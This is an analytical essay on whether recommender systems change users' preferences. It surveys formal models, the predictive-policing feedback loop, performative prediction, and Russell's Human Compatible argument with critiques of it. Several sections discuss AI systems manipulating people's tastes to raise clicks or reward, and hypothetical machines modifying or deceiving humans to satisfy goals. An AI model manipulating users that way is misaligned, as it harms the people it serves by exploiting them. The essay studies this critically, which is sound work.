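Adding new items can help because a recommender with a fixed pool must keep repeating at least one item. If the pool grows at a steady rate, the recommender can limit how often it shows each item. In the simulations, a growing pool stopped degeneration for the random recommender and both learning algorithms, but not for the accurate recommender, which kept showing the favourites. A platform that gains millions of new videos a day could therefore still have the problem if it keeps recommending the same ones.

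Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders predict that someone who likes one woodworking video will like another. They also found that many real systems do not fit the general theory of performative prediction, in which predictions change what they are meant to predict. They modelled matrix factorization, a common technique that describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score. A positive score predicts that the user will like the item.

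Kalimeris and colleagues' main assumption is that a user's real tastes are always a little more extreme than the system's prediction. For a moderately impressionable user, when the system predicts a probability of 67%, the real probability is about 83%. The system corrects its underestimate, but by the time it predicts 83%, the real figure is 86%. They prove that, if the items are varied enough, the system's estimates of the user's tastes become more extreme at every step. The estimates stay constant only if they show no preferences at all, and any small departure from that point grows.

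Unlike most theorists, they also had access to Facebook. They found users for whom videos with borderline nudity made up, on average, more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For 37,000 of these users, they cut the videos' scores to a tenth, while a control group of the same size saw the usual recommendations. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively fewer such videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

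The result is useful to platform operators, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory. If steady exposure had strengthened these users' appetite for such videos, showing fewer of them should have reduced engagement, at least at first. The users may have grown tired of the videos, or may never have liked them as much as the ranking model predicted. The experiment measured interactions, so its results don't show which explanation is correct.

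*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) assumes that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, and that they move further when their reaction is stronger. This rule is called biased assimilation. The paper represents a user's tastes and an item as arrows of length one. Her liking for the item is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose her liking starts at 0.5, and each viewing adds a step in the item's direction to her arrow, equal to a tenth of her current liking, before the arrow is scaled back to length one. Her liking rises to 0.83 after ten viewings and 0.97 after twenty.

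Under this rule, pleasing a user is very easy, because the system only has to find one thing she slightly likes and keep showing it until she loves it. Dean and Morgenstern therefore set the system the harder task of pleasing her while leaving her tastes roughly where they began. They show that a carefully chosen mixture of items can do this if the catalogue is varied enough. They justify this aim by citing warnings from Krueger, Carroll and others that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning might shift preferences. However, keeping her tastes the same would also prevent changes that she would welcome.

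The effect does not require personalization. Dean and Morgenstern describe earlier work which found that, under the same rule, an audience also splits into two opposed camps when everyone watches the same material, even if it is chosen at random. The split then comes from how people respond to content, and a broadcaster would do much the same harm as a recommender.

### How much depends on the assumed rule

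Each of the three models starts from an assumed rule for how users change, so its conclusions are only as reliable as that rule. Psychology offers some support for several such rules, including some that predict opposite changes.

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people like unfamiliar words, symbols and faces better after seeing them repeatedly. This supports the general idea that exposure can increase liking, but not the specific rule in any of the three models, where the direction of change depends on whether the person clicks or already likes the item. A 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper matches biased assimilation more closely. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence, and both groups said it had strengthened their views. But the experiment concerned political beliefs and relied on people's own reports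 of how their views had changed, so it is weak evidence about how someone's taste for woodworking videos changes.

Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, and that this boredom would make the feedback loop correct itself. A system that kept repeating one mildly pleasant item would then lose its audience.

In the simplest rule in Jiang and colleagues' appendix, each exposure multiplies interest by 1 + *k*. If *k* is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten exposures and 117 after fifty. If *k* is −0.1, it falls to 0.35 after ten and continues toward zero, whatever the recommender does. Whether interest grows or shrinks therefore depends on the sign of *k*, which nobody has measured on a real platform for the kinds of interest that worry people.

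The conditions for degeneracy that Jiang and colleagues call very mild are mild mainly for the weak kind. A user who becomes 0.01 less interested in an item each time she clicks on it, and 0.01 more interested each time she ignores it, will hover around the level of interest at which she clicks half the time. She still counts as weakly degenerate, because over infinite time a long enough run of luck will carry her interest past any limit. But under the researchers' click rule, her interest would take more than a billion billion recommendations to drift from 0 to 1, where she would click 73% of the time. About half the items in their simulation behave like this, because they drew each item's step at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and with a negative step, clicking lowers interest and ignoring raises it. Their statement that interest in every item runs off to an extreme is therefore wrong for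 those items.

The proof in Kalimeris and colleagues needs only that real tastes are always more extreme than predicted ones, so it doesn't depend on their particular formula for how strongly people drift. If a user's tastes were always slightly less extreme than predicted, as they might be if she were bored, the same algebra would shrink the system's estimate of them towards zero, provided that the system learned in small enough steps.

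In some models, recommendations also change people, but only up to a point, so there is no runaway loop. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), a user keeps giving some weight to her original opinion. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap between the opinion she eventually holds if she mostly sees one side and the one she holds if she mostly sees the other is 2*γ*(1 − 2*ε*)/(*α* + *γ*). Here *γ* is the weight she gives to recommendations, *α* the weight she gives to her original opinion, and *ε* the share of the time that she sees the less favoured side. If the two weights are equal and *ε* is 0.1, the gap is 0.8, which would be a large effect on a person's politics.

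None of this undermines Chaney and colleagues' finding, because it doesn't assume any rule for how preferences change. It does depend on a rule for how people choose, but they report that it held when they varied how strongly a high position in the list attracts clicks. Claims about extreme content depend more on how people choose. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) models users with settled tastes, few of whom have much interest in extreme material, and finds that a recommender can end up showing less of it. This is another reason not to rely on test accounts like Tufekci's.

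Changes in users' preferences can also affect whether a remedy works. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) adds a penalty for harmful content to the recommender's objective. It finds that the penalty may leave the best policy unchanged if the designer ignores how users' preferences respond to what they see.

More recent work has mostly measured exposure. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares how often different algorithms recommend items that carry content warnings with how often such items appear in users' own histories. For films, recommending the most popular titles amplified this material most, while one matrix factorization method recommended less of it than people had chosen for themselves. For fan fiction, random recommendations amplified it most. Because random recommendations use no information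 about users, a high amplification score does not by itself show that a system has learned what keeps people engaged.

Recommenders built on language models can influence users in a way that none of the models above includes. In those models, an item's effect depends on the item and the user, but a language model can also describe the item and argue for it in words chosen for that user. The anchoring experiments make this worth testing, because displaying a single number changed ratings and prices, while a list without numbers did not. Adomavicius and colleagues had already suggested text as a topic for further study, though they had reviews in mind, not systems that can reply to users.

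## Fairness researchers and predictions that change people

Fairness researchers study whether automated decisions treat some groups of people worse than others. Like the builders of recommenders, they found systems that learned from their own output, but these systems helped decide who got a loan or a job, or whom the police visited. The problem often began with a bad proxy. For example, police records are used as a measure of crime, but they also depend on where the police look for it.

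### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that officers can patrol there. One such program, PredPol, assumed that each crime makes others nearby more likely for a while, just as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that PredPol predicted recorded incidents rather than crime itself, since it had no other data. Residents report some of these incidents, and officers discover the rest only in the places they patrol.

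Ensign and colleagues reduce the problem to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A and each black ball for one in area B. Every day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer patrols the matching area. If she finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer finds her first crime in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and she has a two in three chance of going to A the next day. A second crime there raises the chance to three in four. Before any crime is found, all eleven possible splits of the first ten crimes are equally likely, so the records are as likely to show ten in A and none in B as five in each. The officer's share of days in A eventually settles at a level that depends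 on the starting balls and on luck.

The distortion is more systematic when crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues used drug crime figures for Oakland, California, from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The area with the most police records had 609 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 new ones a day. The area with the second most had 379 and 2.82. The first area therefore has 57% of the two areas' drug crime but 62% of the records, so it starts with 62% of the patrols. On an average day, patrols find about 2.3 crimes there (0.62 × 3.69) and about 1.1 in the other area (0.38 × 2.82). So 68% of the new records come from an area with 57% of the crime, and after 100 days its share of patrols has risen to about 63%. In the researchers' simulation, where old records also gradually disappear, the share approaches 100% within 1,000 days.

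They also prove that the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol, even if the two rates are 10% and 11%, but this could take a very long time. If each area starts with 100 balls in the urn and none are removed, it typically takes about 14,000 recorded crimes to reach a 60–40 split, and trillions to reach 90–10. The loop runs much faster when the software discards old records, because each new record then counts for more.

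Residents' reports reduce the error because they arrive from both areas no matter where the officer is. If reports and discoveries had equal weight in the Oakland example, the paper's formula would put the first area's final share of patrols at about 60%, only three points too high. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues admit is generous. They also propose a correction for the crimes that officers discover. If the officer spends 90% of her days in area A, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes she finds there and 10% of those she finds in area B. This cancels the difference in patrol time, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, so the records grow in proportion to the true crime rates.

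This loop changes the data without necessarily changing anyone's preferences. In the model, crime rates are fixed and nobody in either area behaves differently because of the software. In that respect it resembles Chaney and colleagues' simulation of recommenders, and differs from the degenerate feedback loops in which users' interests run to extremes. But residents of an over-patrolled area never chose the software and can't opt out of it, whereas a viewer whose tastes a recommender has misread can close the app.

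### Learning and steering

Some predictions change the people they describe. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called such predictions performative and gave machine learning a general theory of them in *Performative Prediction*.

Economists had argued about this long before. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey with the same title as the earlier paper, begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would change the economy and so make the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that some published forecast could still come true. Suppose the share of people who vote for a candidate depends on the share that a pollster predicts. The actual share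 can't be below a prediction of 0% or above a prediction of 100%, so if it changes without jumps as the prediction rises, the two must be equal at some point.

Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, which describes how common each combination of characteristics and outcomes is. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with *D*(*θ*), the distribution that results from using a model with settings *θ*. If *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) is the model's error on one case *z*, its performative risk is

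PR(*θ*) = E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(*θ*)</sub>[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)],

the average error on people as they are once the model is in use. Because *θ* appears twice, a model can lower its risk in two ways. It can predict the existing population better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or it can move the population to where prediction is easier, which they call steering.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which takes into account each model's own effect on people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that neither property generally implies the other. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data never contradict the model even when a better one exists.

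Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but a cooking video can illustrate it too. Suppose that 60% of one group of users would watch the video if the platform's predictions had no effect. But the platform promotes what it expects people to watch, so the real rate rises by three percentage points for every ten points its prediction is above 50%. The platform first predicts 60%, which makes the real rate 63%. Retraining raises the prediction to 63%, which makes the real rate 63.9%, and so on until both settle at about 64.3%, the stable point. If a watch counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome at that point is 0.230.

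If the platform instead predicts 75%, the real rate rises only to 67.5%. The prediction is wrong, yet the average error falls to 0.225, the lowest possible, because users who watch 67.5% of the time are easier to predict than users who watch 64.3% of the time. The new model does better only because it changes what users do. On data collected at the stable point, its error would have been 0.241, higher than the old model's.

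Ordinary retraining would not discover this advantage. Under the 75% model, the measured rate is 67.5%, so the next version predicts 67.5%, and further rounds lead back to the stable point. To find the optimum, the platform has to compare models by their results after deployment, as companies do when they test two versions on live users. Retraining alone still influences users, raising viewing from 60% to 64.3%, but the incentive to raise it further affects only an optimizer that can detect the gain, here a reduction in error of only about 2%.

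Retraining does not always settle down, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it will if, roughly, people do not react too strongly to the model. Their condition is *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where *ε* measures how far the data move when the model changes, *γ* how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and *β* how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the error. With a further condition on the error, they also show that stable and optimal models lie close together. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) notes that without such conditions, a model's stability is little guide to whether its performative risk is low.

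The theory defines steering without assuming any particular rule for how tastes develop, which is its great advantage over the recommender models. For the same reason, it can't show that tastes develop at all. Perdomo and colleagues list recommendations that "shape preferences and thus consumption" among their examples but offer no evidence that this happens. In the cooking example, users might watch more only because the video is at the top of the page. The basic theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution, whatever came before it. That fits a change in page layout better than a taste acquired over months, although other researchers have since extended the theory to populations whose behavior also depends on their past.

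### How far a firm can move its users

How much a platform can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this:

*P* = sup<sub>*f*∈*F*</sub> (1/|*U*|) Σ<sub>*u*∈*U*</sub> E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z<sub>f</sub>*(*u*))].

*U* is the set of users and *F* is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm. For each user *u*, *z*(*u*) is her data now and *z<sub>f</sub>*(*u*) is what her data would be if the firm made change *f*. Performative power, *P*, is the average distance that users would move under the change that would move them most. Let *L* be the limit on how quickly the error can change with the data. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that only learns from existing data does at most 4*LP* worse than one that steers users as well as possible, so a firm with no performative power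 gains nothing from trying to steer.

This connects steering to market power. Their economic model covers people who adapt to get a favourable decision, such as video makers who want the platform to promote their channels. Suppose a platform promotes channels that score at least 50, and promotion is worth ten points of effort. Channels that score between 40 and 50 will then put in the effort to reach 50 without getting any better. A platform that foresees this raises the threshold to 60, which keeps them out, but a channel that deserved promotion at 50 must now spend ten points of effort on something worth ten. If a rival offers that channel a deal worth eight, the channel will spend at most two points, so the platform can raise the threshold only to 52. The channels bear the loss, which is largest when they have no alternative to the platform.

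In the same model, a firm has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each person, and two firms offering perfect substitutes have none. Real social networks are poor substitutes, since a user's friends may be on only one of them. Users might change even under strong competition. Hardt and colleagues show that if many identical firms share the population evenly, the market approaches a stable point. In the cooking example, 64.3% of the group would then watch the video rather than 60%, because competition would remove the firms' reason to steer users but not the firms' combined influence on them.

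Hardt and colleagues make clear that performative power is not a measure of harm. A navigation app that clears a traffic jam has considerable power over drivers, who may be grateful for it. Performative power also doesn't have to measure preferences. A poster by Hardt and colleagues lists preferences among the things that platforms shift, and *z*(*u*) could be a survey of someone's tastes, but in practice researchers have measured clicks.

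For a first estimate, Hardt and colleagues used a 2015 study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, a 21% increase. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their Google and Bing results before the page appeared. The extension recorded 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024, nearly all of them on Google. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. On searches that normally show a shopping box, moving the top result down while also showing the box and advertisements reduced its clicks by 66%.

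Such figures are useful to competition authorities. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services and displaying its own prominently. Measuring the loss of clicks shows how much such a change matters without anyone having to define the market.

The experiment also shows how a ranking can seem to confirm itself. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks, so a search engine that learned only from clicks would receive data supporting each order tested. But Google's usual top result received more clicks in first place than other results did there, so relevance also affected clicks.

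Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observe that rearranging the page would have had no effect if stable preferences alone determined clicks. But people with stable preferences may still click the first result because they trust Google or don't read any further. The experiment also could not have detected a shift in preferences, because its design assumes that rearranging one search does not affect what the person does in the next. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) address change over time in *Causal Inference out of Control*. They show how to estimate a platform's effect on consumption, though not on tastes, from observational data, provided that consumption also varies for outside reasons and the platform responds to it strongly enough.

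### Measuring value instead of engagement

One response to the gap between clicks and preferences is to look for a better proxy. Milli and colleagues tried this on Twitter, using measurement theory, which social scientists use to study things they can't observe directly, such as quality of life. The lead author was at Berkeley, home of Stuart Russell's research centre. Jacobs and Wallach had already argued that many harms from computer systems come from a mismatch between what people want to measure and the quantity they use in its place.

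Milli and colleagues treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each user and notification. They needed an "anchor", one behaviour with an assumed meaning, so they assumed that anyone who pressed the "See less often" button did not value the notification. They combined this with a diagram of how the behaviours depend on one another, and used data from Twitter to estimate how strongly each behaviour indicates value. They started by assuming a 50% probability that the user valued the notification. A click raised this to 65%, watching a video to 77% and replying to 93%.

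These numbers depend heavily on the diagram. People often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, and when the researchers left this connection out of the diagram, a click lowered the probability to 32%. The 93% for replies is also hard to reconcile with their remark that people sometimes reply in anger, because the method can't detect a problem when an angry user replies without pressing the button. Milli and colleagues recommend checking the measure against surveys of what users value, but their own evaluation tested only whether the relationships between behaviours looked sensible.

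A better measure of value could stop a platform from promoting posts that users reply to but dislike, but it would not remove the incentive to change users. If months of recommendations have given a woman a taste for woodworking videos, she will not press "See less often" on another one, and the measure will correctly record that she values it. Even a system with a perfect measure of what its users currently value could raise its later scores by making them value things that are easier to supply.

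## Stuart Russell's argument in Human Compatible

AI safety writers were arguing about machines that change people long before most of them became interested in recommenders. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed building simple machines that would learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More intelligent machines would then use what the simple ones had learned as their fixed values, and would receive positive reinforcement whenever people were happy.

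### Machines that make people smile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, objected that there were easier ways to earn that reinforcement. In an email exchange in May 2003, he told Hibbard that either "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, or vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy the machine's goal. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family life, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with things like drug addiction. He wrote that he liked to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but this had never made him think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

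In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky described two ways the plan could fail. The machine might learn the wrong category. If its training photographs include smiles, frowns, cats and boats but no microscopic models of smiling faces, they don't determine whether such a model counts as a smile. Or the machine might learn exactly what a human smile is, grow powerful, and fix people's faces in permanent smiles. Hibbard had answered the charge of misclassification by saying that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than people do, but better recognition would not stop it from altering people's faces.

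By 2008, Hibbard had changed the machine's goal to people's "long-term life satisfaction", but he later conceded in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that the machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He called this an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had already described. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that a machine will lie to people or manipulate them only if doing so raises its utility, the number it maximizes. Hibbard therefore looked for a remedy in the choice of utility function.

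In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of failure "perverse instantiation". *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a group reading the book, explains that the AI does what its makers ask, but in a destructive way they did not foresee. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published an account of Bostrom's attempts to repair one such goal, making people smile. An AI with this goal paralyses people's facial muscles. If its makers forbid that, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres.

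These thought experiments are about machines that nobody had built, and they show without data that a goal can be achieved in a bad way. Stuart Russell instead made a claim about simple software that billions of people were already using.

### The argument and its note

Russell is a professor at Berkeley and co-wrote a leading textbook on AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he presents the recommender as "an inkling" of what could go wrong with machines far more powerful than people. His argument takes up less than two pages and has five premises, although he leaves the third mostly unstated.

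1. Recommenders typically maximize clicks.
2. Users who are more predictable yield more clicks, because the system can show them items they are likely to click on.
3. What users see can change their preferences in ways that make them more predictable.
4. The algorithm learns to change its environment, in this case the user's mind, in order to raise its reward.
5. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

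Russell concludes that recommenders change what people want and push them towards political extremes. His first three premises imply that the system has an incentive to change its users. The fourth adds that the system learns to exploit that incentive, and the fifth explains why the change is towards the extremes.

In note 8 to chapter 1, Russell limits the fourth premise to certain kinds of system. He writes that a simple supervised learning algorithm may not have the effect unless the company uses A/B testing to compare two versions of it on live users. He says bandit and reinforcement learning algorithms will have the effect if they represent the user's state, either explicitly or through the history of her interactions.

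Supervised learning adjusts a model until its predictions match a set of records, such as last month's clicks. Those clicks have already happened, so the model can't improve the match by changing the people who made them. In an A/B test, however, the model's choices affect the clicks that decide the result. The woman in the earlier example is less likely to watch a woodworking video than a cooking video tonight, but her tastes will shift if the system shows her woodworking. Suppose engineers test two models on many users like her, and one model favours cooking while the other happens to favour woodworking. After one evening, the cooking model leads by 0.5 watches per user to 0.4. Over two evenings, the woodworking model leads by 1.1 to 1.0. Engineers who wait for the second evening will keep the woodworking model, even if they don't know that it won by changing people's tastes.

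However, an A/B test only compares versions that someone has already built. It may lead a company to keep a model that changes users, but it doesn't search for one.

Reinforcement learning can search, and the cooking example also shows why Russell's condition about the user's state matters. Many such systems value a recommendation by adding its immediate reward to the reward they expect from the state that follows. If the system's data distinguish a user who has come to like woodworking from one who has not, it values the woodworking video at 1.1 and the cooking video at 1.0. If the data don't distinguish them, the system expects the same tomorrow whichever video it shows, and cooking wins by 0.5 to 0.4. (Some methods instead add up the rewards that actually followed, and could favour woodworking even without such data.)

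The note seems too strong on bandit algorithms. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among several options and learns how much reward each one yields, while still occasionally trying those that have done less well. The standard form counts only the immediate reward from each choice, so it would show the cooking video even if it had the woman's complete history. A bandit algorithm would have the incentive Russell describes if its options were whole recommendation strategies and it scored each one over several months, but that would amount to an automated A/B test.

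The note makes the argument much more defensible, because a company may run a myopic model, a long-horizon model or a mixture, and the argument does not apply equally to all of them. The note is also easy to miss; Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Russell's research centre, repeated the argument from the main text in his summary of the book for AI safety readers but left out the restriction.

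### Predictable users and extreme users

Russell simplifies by assuming that recommenders maximize only clicks. Platforms also reward replies, watch time and much else, but his argument applies equally well to any kind of engagement that changing the user could increase.

The link between predictability and clicks has the same weakness as in Tristan Harris's version. A user who ignores everything is perfectly predictable, but Russell needs users who predictably click. Later in the book he gives a better reason why a machine might modify people's preferences, which is to make them "easier to satisfy", and he cites the recommender as an example. This reason doesn't depend on predictability, and it is close to what Hibbard conceded in 2012.

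But the broader version doesn't imply that users will change in any particular direction. The woman who wants cooking videos on some evenings and woodworking on others would be easier to satisfy if she came to want only woodworking, but just as easy to satisfy if she came to enjoy both every evening, which would widen her tastes. The argument needs the premise about extreme users to conclude that changing preferences leads to political extremism.

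Russell supports that premise briefly and gives no data. He says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. He adds in parentheses that there may be articles die-hard centrists reliably click on, but that it is hard to imagine what those articles would be.

"Extreme" can mean two things here. In the mathematical models of recommenders, a user is extreme if she feels strongly about particular items, whatever they are. Such users are more predictable almost by definition, since someone who clicks 95% of the time is easier to predict than someone who clicks half the time. In politics, a person is extreme if her views are far from the centre. She may click eagerly on partisan articles, but a centrist may click just as eagerly on football highlights, in which case a platform that shows both gains nothing by converting the centrist. Russell's premise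 is more plausible for a feed that contains only political news. Even there, testing it would require measuring how often people with different views click, and checking that a person who moves towards an extreme comes to click like those already there.

Exposure can also make people more predictable without changing what they want. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who questioned Russell's argument in 2021, gave the example of a viewer who discovers a new YouTube channel and then clicks on its later videos. The recommender benefits from introducing her to the channel, but it may only have shown her something she would already have liked. Russell makes the same distinction in a later chapter. He has never tried durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage, and tasting it would teach him about a preference he already had. He calls this a preference update, as opposed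 to a preference change. He doesn't apply the distinction to recommenders, though doing so would have made his argument more careful.

### Whether current systems learn to do it

Freitas-Groff had no doubt that a sufficiently sophisticated system could and would change people to make them more predictable, but the claim that existing systems were doing so surprised him. He expected any gain from changing people to be lost among random noise and the much larger gains from showing people what they already liked.

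Whether a recommendation gains more clicks immediately or by changing the user's tastes depends mainly on how long the change lasts. Suppose a provocative video has a 12% chance of a click and an ordinary one has a 10% chance, so showing the provocative one gains 0.02 clicks immediately. Suppose it also makes the user 0.1 percentage points more likely to click on each later recommendation by shifting her tastes. If the shift lasts for ten recommendations, it adds 0.01 clicks, half the immediate gain. If it lasts for a thousand, it adds a whole click, fifty times the immediate gain. Freitas-Groff's objection is strong if one recommendation rarely has such a lasting effect. That seems likely to me for ordinary videos, but neither Freitas-Groff nor Russell offered a measurement.

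Noise is easier to quantify. A user who clicks on about 10% of a thousand recommendations will often finish ten clicks above or below her average by chance, so one extra click can't be detected in her record alone. A company that showed the provocative video to one group and not to another could usually detect the extra click with about 1,400 users in each group, if users differed only by chance. Real users differ much more, but large platforms have hundreds of millions of them. A learning algorithm's task is harder because it must identify which of the thousand recommendations caused the extra click. Noise is therefore a better objection to the idea that a model learns to change users than to the idea that A/B tests favour models that do.

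In this example, even a myopic recommender would choose the provocative video, since it gets more clicks immediately. The discussion that followed Freitas-Groff's objection produced a good test for such cases, which is whether training would still select a model that shows extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable. If it would, the benefit of changing users does not explain why the model shows extreme content. Better evidence for Russell's mechanism would be a system that gives up clicks now to get more later, as a long-horizon system does when it shows the woodworking video.

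One respondent to Freitas-Groff pointed out that Facebook had at least experimented with deep reinforcement learning to manage its notifications. The engineers used a method that takes later rewards into account, which suggested some planning ahead. This is relevant evidence because it shows that a major platform had tried one of the methods named in Russell's note. But the respondent conceded that a myopic method might have worked equally well, and that the system's incentive depended on whether its data about users reflected their preferences. A system that decides when to notify someone also has less opportunity to change her politics than one that chooses what appears in her feed.

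Another reply compared recommenders to partisan news channels, which many people blame for changing a relative's views. If television can do this, a recommender that sends people to similar material probably can too. Freitas-Groff answered that most of the evidence was anecdotal, and that a channel changes views through long exposure, whereas a recommender has to get the user to click at each step. The comparison supports the claim that content influences people but not the claim of learned exploitation, because a television channel can change its viewers without an algorithm that learns to.

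### Turner's objection about reward

Russell writes that the algorithm modifies the user's mind "in order to maximize its own reward". Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had spent two summers at Russell's centre, thinks this is the wrong way to talk about reward. In Turner's view, reward is a signal that training uses to strengthen or weaken whatever processes inside the model produced its recent behaviour, not a goal the system pursues or an incentive it responds to. Turner made the point in a note he added to his admiring review of *Human Compatible*, because the review had treated reward as specifying a goal.

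The objection weakens Russell's comparison of the algorithm to a "rational entity" more than it weakens his overall argument. Russell says elsewhere in the book that click-through algorithms don't know in any meaningful sense that humans exist. If some recommendations happen to shift users' tastes, more clicks follow, and training credits those recommendations with the clicks, then training will make similar recommendations more likely. This happens even if nothing in the system wants clicks or represents a human mind.

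On Turner's view, Russell's supporters have to show that a system made recommendations during training that changed its users, and that the extra clicks came soon enough for training to connect them to those recommendations. Showing that the system would receive more reward if it changed its users isn't enough. *RecoMind*, the long-horizon system tested on a video platform, counted rewards only within a single session, so clicks gained a month later from a change in a user's taste could not have reinforced the recommendation that caused the change, however many there were.

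### From recommenders to more capable machines

Russell expects the problem to grow as machines come to understand people. He says a machine can change someone's behaviour by changing her circumstances, for example by paying or threatening her, but this is expensive and difficult for a computer. It can also change her expectations and objectives, which is much easier for a machine that is in contact with her for hours a day and controls much of what she reads and watches. Even a machine with a benign goal could do this. Russell suggests that one meant to reduce energy use might gradually persuade people to have fewer children.

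Russell thinks it is impossible to forbid machines to change human preferences, since even a useful household robot would change what its owner wants. He suggests instead that machines could learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about how their own preferences change. Someone might welcome whatever changes come from travel or debate without knowing in advance what they will be. Russell favours such open-ended processes because a person who asks for one specific change often has the new preference already. For example, someone who says she wants to want less cake already prefers a future with less cake but lacks the ability to act on that preference.

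Russell's suggestion gives a recommender's designers a better goal than keeping everyone's tastes fixed. But a system that can change what people want may also be able to change how they want to be changed, and the suggestion does not by itself remove the incentive to do so.

### Fascism, the European Union and NATO

Russell says the consequences of click-maximizing algorithms include the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract that underpins democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. He allows that the algorithms "had a helping hand from some humans". He cites no source for these claims and qualifies only the last with "potentially".

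Russell's claims about national politics need far more evidence than his argument about incentives. Someone would have to show that recommenders moved many people towards extreme views, that these people then voted or organized differently, and that this changed national politics more than slightly. Each step requires a comparison with what would have happened without recommenders, in countries where wages, migration, wars and party leaders were also affecting politics. Evidence that recommenders radicalize people would support only the first step.

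Either part of Russell's case could also be true without the other. A long-horizon system might have an incentive to change its users even if recommenders have had no effect on any election. If recommenders did strengthen the far right, the cause might be a myopic system that gave extreme videos to people who already liked them.

Russell has since put the point more mildly, at least once. In a report on his centre's work, Russell (2022) and his staff write that recommenders influence "to a degree" what people think and feel. They say that systems with the fixed objective of maximizing engagement have driven a movement towards extremes, which has eroded civility "at best" and arguably threatens political stability. There they leave out fascism, NATO and the premise about predictable users, but they still state as a fact that recommenders have made people more extreme. The 2023 reprint of *Human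 Compatible* adds an afterword but keeps the original sentence about fascism, the European Union and NATO in its first chapter.

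## Testing the incentive in formal models and simulations

Russell's premises imply that some recommenders would gain by changing their users, and that some would learn to do it. Researchers have tested both ideas with mathematical models and with simulated users, whose preferences they can observe directly.

Suppose a recommender can show a user one of two items each round. She clicks item A 60% of the time. She clicks item B 50% of the time at first, but after seeing it three times she acquires a taste for it and clicks it 90% of the time. Over ten rounds, always showing A yields an expected 10 × 0.6 = 6 clicks, while always showing B yields 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.8. A leads by 1.8 clicks to 1.5 after three rounds, the two are level at 2.4 after four, and B leads from the fifth round on. Changing her taste therefore increases total expected clicks only if they are counted over at least five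 rounds.

### How an A/B test selects the change

A ten-round A/B test would select the program that shows B even if neither program plans ahead, just as the two-evening test selected the woodworking model. Suppose both programs rank items by the chance of an immediate click. One estimates those chances accurately and shows A. The other overrates B because of a flaw in its training data, so it shows B. The flawed program gets 1.8 more clicks per user. With only a hundred users in each group, that gap would be about nine times the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance.

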